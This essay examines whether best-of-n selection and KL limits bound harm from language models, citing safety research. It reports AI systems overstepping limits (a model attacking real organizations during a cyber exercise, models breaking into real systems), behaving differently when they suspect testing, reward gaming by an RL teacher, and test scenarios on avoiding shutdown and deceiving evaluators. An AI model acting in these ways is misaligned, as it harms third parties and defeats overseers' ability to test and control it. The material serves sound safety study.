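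Selection among a modest number of samples can't produce such a model. Best-of-n would need more than 70 million draws to raise the harm rate from one in a billion to 7 percent. Block and Polyanskiy give a general version of this result. They ask how many samples from one distribution a program needs to pick one that looks like a sample from another. If only the KL divergence between the two is known, the number can grow exponentially with that divergence divided by the permitted error. Their hardest cases are also two-outcome distributions, in which a very rare outcome becomes moderately common.

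Models trained to imitate best-of-n lose the bound for a related reason. Sessa and colleagues train a language model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution in a single draw, which avoids sampling n times. The training reduces a weighted average of the KL divergences in both directions, and a small average still allows a huge probability ratio for a few rare outputs. The method also works in rounds, each imitating best-of-n applied to a recent version of the model. Best-of-n applied to a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² applied to the original, so ten exact rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. A developer who reports only the two samples per round would greatly understate how strongly the process selects.

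### Penalized optimization and soft best-of-n

A penalty on KL divergence can still limit the ratio if the optimization is exact. Suppose a developer maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution. The optimal distribution is each output's base probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by the base average of exp(score/β) so that the probabilities sum to 1. That average is at least exp(lowest score/β), so the ratio of an output's new probability to its base probability cannot exceed exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

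With scores between 0 and 1, this limit is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The model that causes harm 7 percent of the time would be the exact optimum if harmful outputs scored about 18β higher than everything else, which would multiply their odds by exp(18), or around 66 million. A limit on KL divergence alone allows such a gap, but a fixed penalty combined with a narrow range of scores does not.

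In practice, neither condition is guaranteed. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no highest or lowest score, because their final step can output any number. A developer could clip the scores to a fixed range, but training would still only approximate the optimum. A trained model can give some rare outputs much higher probabilities than the formula does.

Ichihara and colleagues offer another interpretation of the KL penalty, as protection against an opponent with a limited budget for making the reward model overrate outputs. Within that budget, the opponent can overrate outputs with total base probability p by at most β·ln(1/p). For β = 0.1 and outputs that occur once in a billion draws, this is about 2.1 points of score. The quantilizer's opponent can assign those outputs a cost proportional to 1/p, which is a billion times the average cost of the base distribution. The quantilizer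 is therefore suited to rare catastrophes and the KL penalty to moderate scoring errors.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects KL-penalized optimization with selection. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. When λ is very high, it picks a candidate regardless of score, which is the same as drawing once from the base distribution. As n grows, the output distribution converges to the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β = λ.

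Soft best-of-n returns one of its n candidates, so its ratio can't exceed n. When scores lie between 0 and 1, there is a tighter limit. A candidate has the best chance of selection if it scores 1 and all the others score 0, which gives a maximum ratio of

n·exp(1/λ) / (exp(1/λ) + n − 1).

For n = 100, this is 2.7 when λ = 1, 6.9 when λ = 0.5, and 60 when λ = 0.2. The ratio stays below exp(1/λ) however many samples the program draws, so λ limits the risk much as N/k does. The N/k rule has the advantage of using only the ranking, so it works for reward models with unbounded scores.

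### Temperature and greedy decoding

Soft best-of-n applies its temperature when choosing among finished answers. The n-times bound does not cover the more familiar sampling temperature, which applies to each token as the model writes. At sampling temperature τ, the program raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favor tokens that were already likely. At the extreme, greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

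Suppose a model can answer a question in 98 ways, each a single token. One answer is harmful and has a probability of 3 percent, while the other 97 are different wordings of safe advice, with 1 percent each. A program that draws just one answer gives the harmful one this often:

| Sampling setting | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 8.5% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 45.5% |
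| Greedy decoding | 100% |

Even with n = 1, where there is no selection, greedy decoding makes the harmful answer 33 times as likely. Lower temperatures can also suppress harm. For example, greedy decoding would remove the danger if the safe advice had one standard wording and the harmful answer were rare.

In longer answers, the effect compounds over tokens. Suppose the model chooses between two options at each of 200 steps, and the answer always takes the one with probability 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, this answer becomes 2.7 trillion times as likely as at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, it becomes about 10^44 times as likely. Another common setting discards unlikely tokens. If it removes the least likely tenth of the probability at every step, a 200-token answer can become 1.4 billion times as likely. The effect also compounds when the program selects separately for each token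 or block of text, although each selection obeys the bound.

Beirami and colleagues tested a selection rule that resembles greedy decoding but stays within the bound. They drew n complete answers and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. In the example with 98 answers, best-of-8 under this rule returns the harmful answer 21.6 percent of the time, within the limit of 24 percent.

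The bound applies at any sampling temperature if the temperature is counted as part of the base distribution. For a program that draws its candidates at temperature 0.5, the base distribution is the model's output at that temperature, and selection multiplies the harm in that distribution by at most n. The base harm rate must therefore be measured at the same temperature. Someone who measured 3 percent at temperature 1 and deployed best-of-4 at temperature 0.5 would expect harm at most 12 percent of the time, but the true figure could be 30 percent.

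## Whether pretrained text is a safe base distribution

Best-of-n multiplies expected harm by at most n, so its safety depends on the expected harm of a single sample from the base distribution. The second premise of the argument for transfer is that this harm is very low. This requires much more than most samples being harmless, so the premise doesn't follow from the fact that a pretrained model imitates human writing, most of which is harmless.

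A base distribution is safe enough if its expected harm, weighted by severity, is low for the prompt in use. That expected harm has to be lower when n is larger or the system makes more decisions.

Typical human text can fall far short of this. Suppose that one in 500 replies about blocked sinks on web forums recommends mixing bleach with vinegar. A model that imitates these forums perfectly will recommend it equally often, so its base harm rate is 0.2 percent, and the limit for best-of-64 is 64 times that, or 12.8 percent.

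*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how well pretrained models and their post-trained versions match human behavior. The pretrained model did better in almost every comparison, and the best match came from a pretrained model with 72 billion parameters. The match also improved across generations of Qwen models. The paper calls this match "behavioral alignment", but a model does well by giving a high probability to whatever people did, including their mistakes, so it isn't a measure of safety. Better imitation should bring a model's harm rate closer to that of the people it imitates, but their rate may not be low.

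### An experiment on what the training text contains

The training text includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the material about AI.

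Their test has 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between the action developers would want and a misaligned one. The misaligned action would help a system pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals in the official specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 write the scenarios from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. They presented each scenario in eight formats, and listed each action first in half of them.

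All four models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. For one model, a filter removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9 percent of the web documents. Two others also trained on synthetic documents, about 1 percent of their training text, in which AI systems faced situations like those in the test. The AI took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the test questions. Tice and colleagues held out the remaining 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effects would carry over to them.

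| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The improvement carried over to the held-out questions, but the harm from adding bad examples did not.

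The differences also persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers, including safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on unfiltered text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one pretrained on text about aligned AI. But the ranking changed, and the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI ended up better than the unfiltered one, possibly because early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier for later training to target.

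### What the misalignment rates can show

These percentages are not base harm rates, because a model that answered at random or always picked the first option would choose the misaligned action half the time. The 45 and 51 percent figures are close enough to chance that they may partly reflect small models failing to understand the questions. Random answering can't explain the gap between 45 and 9 percent, so that gap is much stronger evidence.

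Choosing a misaligned action on the test is also different from carrying it out. The test offers that action as one of only two answers. In open-ended writing, the same model might propose it once in a thousand samples, or never. Tice and colleagues say that they measure propensities rather than execution, and that their models lack the skills for more realistic tests, such as using tools over a long task.

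If the figures were base harm rates, the limit would be informative only for small n. It would become vacuous at n = 3 for a rate of 45 percent, and at n = 12 for a rate of 9 percent, the best result on the covered questions.

The experiment undermines the idea that pretrained text is safe by default. Changing 1 percent of the training text moved the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, so base distributions learned from nearly the same text can differ greatly in safety. Safety also depends on which part of the text a prompt draws on. A model playing an AI assistant may follow the many accounts, some of them fictional, of what AI systems might do. Jermyn's proposal prompts the model for the plan of a good person, which would draw on other material. Tice and colleagues did not test this proposal.

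It is uncertain how this carries over to larger models. Tice and colleagues note that their models are orders of magnitude smaller than the largest production models. They cite evidence that pretraining's influence grows with model size, but say nobody knows how interventions like theirs scale.

### When the base is a post-trained model

Most people who use best-of-n draw their samples from a post-trained model. Post-training can greatly reduce the base harm rate on ordinary prompts, but it does not make the rate low on every prompt, even for the most capable models.

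In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyberattack safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases were off.

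Nine in 43 is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. If a program had treated each run as one sample and kept the most successful of five, the limit on harm would have been above 100 percent. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

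An average over many prompts can hide such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate group of incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, or one in 120 million. All four occurred in one partner's cybersecurity evaluations, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. An earlier scan had found three of the four in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It covered only cyber evaluations in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet.

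The second rate is about 2,500 times the first. Each is correct for its own set of transcripts, but someone planning to run best-of-n on cybersecurity tasks with internet access would badly underestimate the rate if they relied on the first.

### The prompt as a selection of its own

A prompt changes the distribution before best-of-n selection begins. Ryan Carey (2021) argued in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that this already makes the guarantee very weak. On this view, a language model that generates human-like text is a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, and this probability is tiny.

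The argument treats the model's distribution over whole documents as the trusted base. Let p be the probability that a document begins with the prompt. Conditioning on the prompt discards every document that begins differently and makes each remaining one 1/p times as likely. A quantilizer with q = p does the same if its score ranks those documents first. The expected cost given the prompt is therefore at most 1/p times the expected cost of a random document, and best-of-n sampling raises that limit to n/p times.

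This limit is useless for realistic prompts. If a prompt has 20 tokens, each with a probability of one tenth, the prompt's probability p is 10^−20. Even if only one document in a trillion is harmful, the limit on the probability of harm is then 100 million, far above 1. The worst case is also possible. If all the harmful documents and no harmless ones began with the same rare sentence, using that sentence as a prompt would produce harm every time.

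One reply is that a developer can include the prompt in the base distribution, as with the sampling temperature, instead of starting from random documents. The best-of-n bound holds for whatever distribution the candidates come from, so selection raises the harm rate on that prompt by at most a factor of n, however small the prompt's probability p. Most prompts also change the harm rate by far less than a factor of 1/p. For example, a question about a blocked sink is improbable but has little to do with most kinds of harm.

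This reply is correct, but it replaces one assumption about the model with a separate assumption for every prompt. Suppose that 999 prompts in a thousand never lead to harm, while the remaining one has a base harm rate of 1 percent. The average rate is one in 100,000. If harmful answers score highest, best-of-64 produces these results:

| | Base harm rate | Harm under best-of-64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
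| Average over all prompts | 0.001% | 0.047% | 0.064% |
| The one bad prompt | 1% | 47% | 64% |

Average harm across prompts is still within the n-times limit, so a company that cares only about total harm could rely on it, as long as people keep sending the same mix of prompts. Someone who sends the bad prompt gets almost no protection, and an attacker would send only that prompt.

### How a short prompt can bring out rare behavior

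An attacker may not need to search for long. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a prompt of moderate length can bring out any bad behavior a model retains, however rare at first.

They describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Each sentence of the prompt shifts these weights toward whichever component was more likely to write it. A sentence typical of the bad component adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of that component's odds, so β measures how easy it is to tell the components apart.

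Suppose α is one in 66 million, whose natural logarithm is about −18, and each sentence adds exactly 5 to the log-odds of the bad component. The odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of the good component after three sentences, and about 7 to 1 in favor of the bad one after four. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so if the bad component were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than two more sentences.

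Wolf and colleagues then ask whether best-of-n can help if it picks the best-behaved of n answers. This is the most favorable kind of selection, because it uses the true quality of behavior in place of an imperfect proxy score. To defeat it, the attacker has to make all n answers bad. The theorem guarantees that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough:

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 + ln n],

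where ε is how far the model's average behavior may remain from the worst level that the bad component guarantees. Without selection, the formula is the same except for the last term. Best-of-n therefore adds only (ln n)/β sentences.

The example shows why this is so little, since a fifth sentence cancels nearly all the benefit of 64 samples. After four sentences, about 12 percent of answers come from the good component. 64 samples include at least one of them more than 99.9 percent of the time, so best-of-64 selection almost completely restores good behavior. After a fifth sentence, only about one answer in 1,100 is good, and 64 samples include a good one less than 6 percent of the time.

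Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, and ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30. For n = 64, these estimates give an extra length of 0.2 to 0.8 sentences. In an experiment with a post-trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, about three sentences were enough to bring out the negative behavior. Placing an instruction to behave well before the attacker's text delayed this by about one sentence.

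These estimates have weaknesses. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The behaviors they tested, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are much milder than a catastrophe and probably more common in the training text. The theorem also concerns deliberately constructed prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would write one by accident.

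Pretrained models have this problem too. Wolf and colleagues describe them as unaligned and easy to provoke into bad behavior. They found that β was about five times smaller for a pretrained model than for a post-trained one, and conjecture that post-training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior. If so, post-training lowers the base harm rate on ordinary prompts but lets each hostile sentence push the model further toward bad behavior.

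If the mixture model is even roughly right, no developer can claim a low base harm rate for every possible prompt. A low rate is easier to defend when the developer writes the whole prompt and keeps out text from users, websites and other sources that an attacker could influence.

### Estimating the base harm rate

Even for a single fixed prompt, a developer has to measure the base harm rate. Suppose the developer draws m answers, checks them all and finds no harm. If the true rate were 3/m, the chance of finding none would be only about 5 percent. The developer can therefore say with about 95 percent confidence that the base harm rate is below 3/m, and that the harm rate after selecting among n samples is below 3n/m.

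With 10,000 clean samples, the limit is 0.03 percent before selection and 1.9 percent for best-of-64. Other combinations give these limits after selection:

| Clean samples (m) | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 19% | Vacuous |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 1.9% | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012% | 0.019% | 0.3% |

To show that best-of-64 causes harm less than once in a million selections, the developer would need 192 million clean samples for that one prompt. The calculation assumes that the checker detects every harmful answer. If the checker misses half, all these limits double.

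The developer could instead run best-of-64 10,000 times and check only the answers it returns. If all of them are harmless, the limit on harm after selection is 0.03 percent, which is 64 times lower for the same amount of checking. However, this requires generating 640,000 answers, and checking all of those as base samples would give the same 0.03 percent limit. Testing only the selected answers saves labor, but the result applies only to that reward model and that n. The main practical advantage of reasoning from the base distribution is that a limit based on unselected samples still holds if someone later replaces the reward model with a worse one.

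### Forecasting harm from small tests

Counting harmful answers wastes information, because a prompt can have a harm rate well above zero and still produce none during a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that one sampled answer shows a particular behavior. For a harmful behavior, this is the prompt's base harm rate for that kind of harm. They use a small set of test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

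The method works in four steps:

1. Compute the elicitation probability for each test prompt. If the behavior is writing one specific harmful sentence, the model's own token probabilities give the answer without any sampling.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities and transform each to −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability.
3. Fit a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed them.
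4. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as one prompt in 90,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the shape of the upper tail makes this relationship nearly linear.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used another model to generate 100,000 prompts. They then made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared those forecasts with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The tests covered two post-trained Claude models and the pretrained models they were built from.

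| | Their method | Simpler method (log-normal fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts did better, with 72 percent coming within a factor of ten of the truth, so some must have missed by far more. A second experiment gave a Claude model different instructions about its role and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The average error there was only 0.06 powers of ten, but a choice between two given answers rarely involves tiny probabilities.

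Any error in the forecast changes the limit for best-of-n by the same factor. If a developer forecasts a rate of one in 100,000 for the worst prompt, the limit for best-of-64 is 0.064 percent. If that forecast is 50 times too low, the correct limit is 3.2 percent. About a third of the forecasts were too low, so a developer who wants a safety margin would have to add one.

The method also requires the test prompts to resemble the prompts in actual use. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two sets differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Someone must also name the harm in advance, whereas a quantilizer is supposed to protect against harms that nobody thought of.

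*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often at least one of many attempts at the same harmful request succeeds. This is how often best-of-n would return a harmful answer if harmful answers always scored highest. Using 100 attempts per request, the paper's method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

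They get this accuracy by modeling how harm rates vary between requests. If every request has a harm rate of 1 percent, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on 63 percent of requests. If half the requests have a rate of 2 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is the same, but at least one attempt succeeds on only 43 percent of requests. The average harm rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the effect of selection at large n.

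### Why rare severe harms dominate

Success rates treat all harmful answers alike, but expected cost does not. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| Harm | Base rate | Cost when it happens | Expected cost per sample | Expected cases in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that wastes an afternoon | 1 in 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Advice that injures someone | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
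| A catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 | 0.001 |

The catastrophe accounts for 89 percent of the expected cost, but a test of 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss it. The developer would then probably estimate the expected cost at about a tenth of its true value or less.

The 95 percent limit doesn't fix this. If the test includes no catastrophes, the developer can conclude only that their rate is below three in 10,000. At a cost of 10 million per catastrophe, the expected cost could be as high as 3,000 per sample, which is 3,000 times the true figure for catastrophes. Lowering the limit to the true figure would take 30 million samples without a catastrophe. If an output's cost has no upper limit, no number of such samples can limit the expected cost.

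A developer can do more by limiting what an output can cause. If people review every answer before anyone acts on it, and this keeps the cost of any answer below 100, then 10,000 samples without serious harm limit the expected cost of serious harm to 0.03. But the safety then comes mostly from the review, not the base distribution.

### When the model may recognize the test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. A model may be able to tell the two apart. If it can, the test prompts differ from those in use, and a low harm rate in tests need not, in principle, hold in use.

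*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by Jordan Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that AISI published in December 2026, found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96 percent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

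A pessimistic assumption is that a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and never considers this in actual use. Only 4 percent of the test runs would then be informative, so ten thousand clean runs would count as 400, and the limit for best-of-64 would rise from 1.9 percent to 48 percent. If the model recognized every test, clean results would provide no limit.

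A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently, and the evidence on this is incomplete. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped some choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

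Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested offer more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increases covert harmful behavior and adding it reduces such behavior. This suggests that tests underestimate how much harm models do in use.

The opposite error can also occur. In the simulated versions of AISI's exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. A model that makes this mistake may cause more harm when it believes it is in a test. But Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions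 a simulation.

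## Whether an imitator of safe people is itself safe

One reason to trust a language model as a base distribution is that it learned from trustworthy people, but even a good imitator can give some probability to actions those people never take. Suppose competent advisers never recommend mixing bleach with vinegar. Best-of-n selection would never produce that recommendation from a perfect imitator, because n times zero is zero. But if the model gives it even a small probability, selection can multiply that probability by up to n.

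### What imitation training penalizes

Imitation training adjusts a model until it gives high probability to what people did. This is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's, as *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, explains. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In this order it averages over what people do, so training penalizes a model heavily for giving very low probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a little probability to something they don't do.

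If people take an action once in a thousand decisions and the model gives it zero probability, the divergence is infinite. If people never take the action and the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is only 0.001 nats. Training therefore penalizes the first error far more heavily than the second.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-outcome example of what can go wrong. With numbers filled in, a trusted person never takes a harmful action, and a model of that person takes it 0.5 percent of the time. The person's divergence from the model is then only 0.005 nats. A new system that also takes the action 0.5 percent of the time has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does. Small divergences of both the person and the new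 system from the model therefore don't limit the new system's divergence from the person.

This example does not yet involve any selection. If someone applies best-of-16 to the model, the limit on harm is 16 times the model's rate, or 8 percent. Using the person's rate instead would give a limit of zero.

More data shrinks this error in familiar situations. If people faced 10,000 similar decisions and never took the action, a rate of 0.5 percent would explain that record very poorly, because the chance of it at that rate is less than one in 10^21. No such record exists for a situation unlike anything in the training data.

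### A Bayesian imitator in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can persist however much data the imitator has. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian one, which predicts the next action by taking a weighted average over every computer program that might predict it. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, so simpler programs count for more. As data on trusted people's actions comes in, weight shifts toward the programs that predicted those actions well.

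A separate system tries to maximize a reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator under a limit. The theorem shows how small a limit can still admit a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with nearly the highest possible reward:

1. Pick an event that has never happened in the record and is simple to describe, such as the first conversation dated 2027.
2. Take any program in the imitator's collection and add an instruction to stop imitating people once that event happens and pursue high reward instead. Let Δ be the number of bits this adds. It covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that sets the target, and a fixed amount of code for finding a good policy.
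3. By the length rule, the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both programs make identical predictions. No observation can favor one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. When the event happens, the altered programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and all of them now predict the high-reward policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it.
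6. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over the whole rest of the episode.

If Δ is 20, a budget of 13.9 nats is enough to abandon human behavior completely. The proof does not depend on how the people behaved. Even if they would never follow the high-reward policy, the imitator would still have to give it enough weight for that budget to suffice.

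The amount of data matters only in the first step, because a longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues show that more data helps extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A system can also imitate people with almost no KL divergence until something new happens, and then use its KL budget.

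### How far the idealization reaches

No computer can run this imitator, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization on the grounds that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully. The theorem establishes only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, and training might not find it. The theorem also doesn't show that such a policy is harmful. For that, they consider a system that could secure its reward permanently by escaping human control, and assume that nearly maximal reward requires something of that sort.

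Δ matters a great deal, and nobody has calculated it. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small, about the code needed for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 125 characters of ordinary code are 1,000 bits. With Δ at 1,000, the bad policy's probability under the imitator might be less than one in 10^300, and adopting that policy would take a KL budget of about 690 nats. Simplicity in a real network isn't measured in lines of code, so researchers have to find the probability of a given behavior by experiment.

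There is also an argument that imitators are safe when nobody optimizes against them. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger worried that a model trained to imitate human decisions would learn a planning process. In one version of this worry, "accomplish this goal optimally" is a simpler rule than "accomplish it as a human would", so an imitator might adopt the simpler rule and seek power. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that it would be an oddly complicated explanation that people plan optimally in a few special contexts and like humans everywhere else. An imitator that took total control of humanity would be imitating humans very badly, since no human has ever done so.

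This argument is compatible with the theorem, which has two of the same authors. The cumbersome explanation is the altered program from the proof, which gets little weight because it is longer, so a single sample from the imitator will rarely follow it. The danger comes from a system that searches for behavior that follows the altered program and makes it more likely. Cohen and Hutter's argument is weaker when the imitator has power that no person has ever had. There is no record of what people do with such power, so we can't tell from the data what a faithful imitation would be.

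### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, the pretrained version of Mixtral. They had it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student by writing the student's lines. A second system, which started from Mixtral's own probabilities, wrote the teacher's lines and learned by reinforcement (trial and error guided by a reward). After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each transcript ended at 256 tokens.

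Cohen and colleagues built a hard limit into the teacher that capped the total KL divergence over the whole transcript at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others, instead of using the usual KL penalty on each token.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which count as neutral and score 0.5 each. Because empty exchanges are short, many fit in the transcript. Forty of them score 20 points, while five delighted replies score at most 5. The teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used almost the whole budget trying to, with moderate success.

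Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. When the researchers doubled the transcript to 512 tokens and kept the limit on total divergence the same, silence was about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token halved, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone tracking that figure.

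The researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

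The teacher may also have moved away from the people whose text Mixtral learned from. A limit of 10 nats lets it adopt a pattern that occurs in about one in 22,000 transcripts. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher stayed within 10 nats of the model but ended up more than 10 nats from people. Their claim is a judgment about the training text, which they did not measure.

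The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an optimizer can easily redirect an imitator toward a simple behavior that people rarely or never show. It doesn't test whether high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence happens to be simple and earn a high reward in this setup. The evidence is also limited to one base model and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

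These results date from 2024 and come from a model far weaker than those of late 2026. When Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025, they still described the systems of that time as too weak to show the theorized failure precisely. A stronger imitator might assign less probability to repeated silence, or it might recognize and continue such patterns more readily.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter likens the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. In both cases an optimizer exploits a faulty measure while staying inside a constraint meant to keep it close to normal. The commenter suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of the output as well as to its tokens, since "the teacher never speaks" would look odd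 in a summary. The commenter says tests are needed to find out whether an odd summary would also be improbable.

### What this means for a limit on the ratio

The theorem and the experiment both concern limits on KL divergence, and Cohen and colleagues did not test limits on the probability ratio. Their proof still matters for those limits because it gives a lower bound on the imitator's base harm rate after a new event. If the high-reward policy is harmful, that rate is at least 2^−Δ, even if the people it imitates would never cause that harm.

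Best-of-n can multiply the imitator's probability of following the bad policy by at most n, provided the program draws n whole episodes and selects once. Suppose this probability is 2^−20, or about one in a million, over a whole episode. Best-of-16 raises it to at most 2^−16, or one in 65,536. A system limited only to the same KL divergence from the imitator as best-of-16 could follow the bad policy about 16 percent of the time.

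Here is the same calculation for best-of-64 and other values of Δ, assuming that the imitator's probability is exactly at the floor:

| Δ (bits) | Imitator's probability of the bad policy | Limit after best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 16 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 17 billion |

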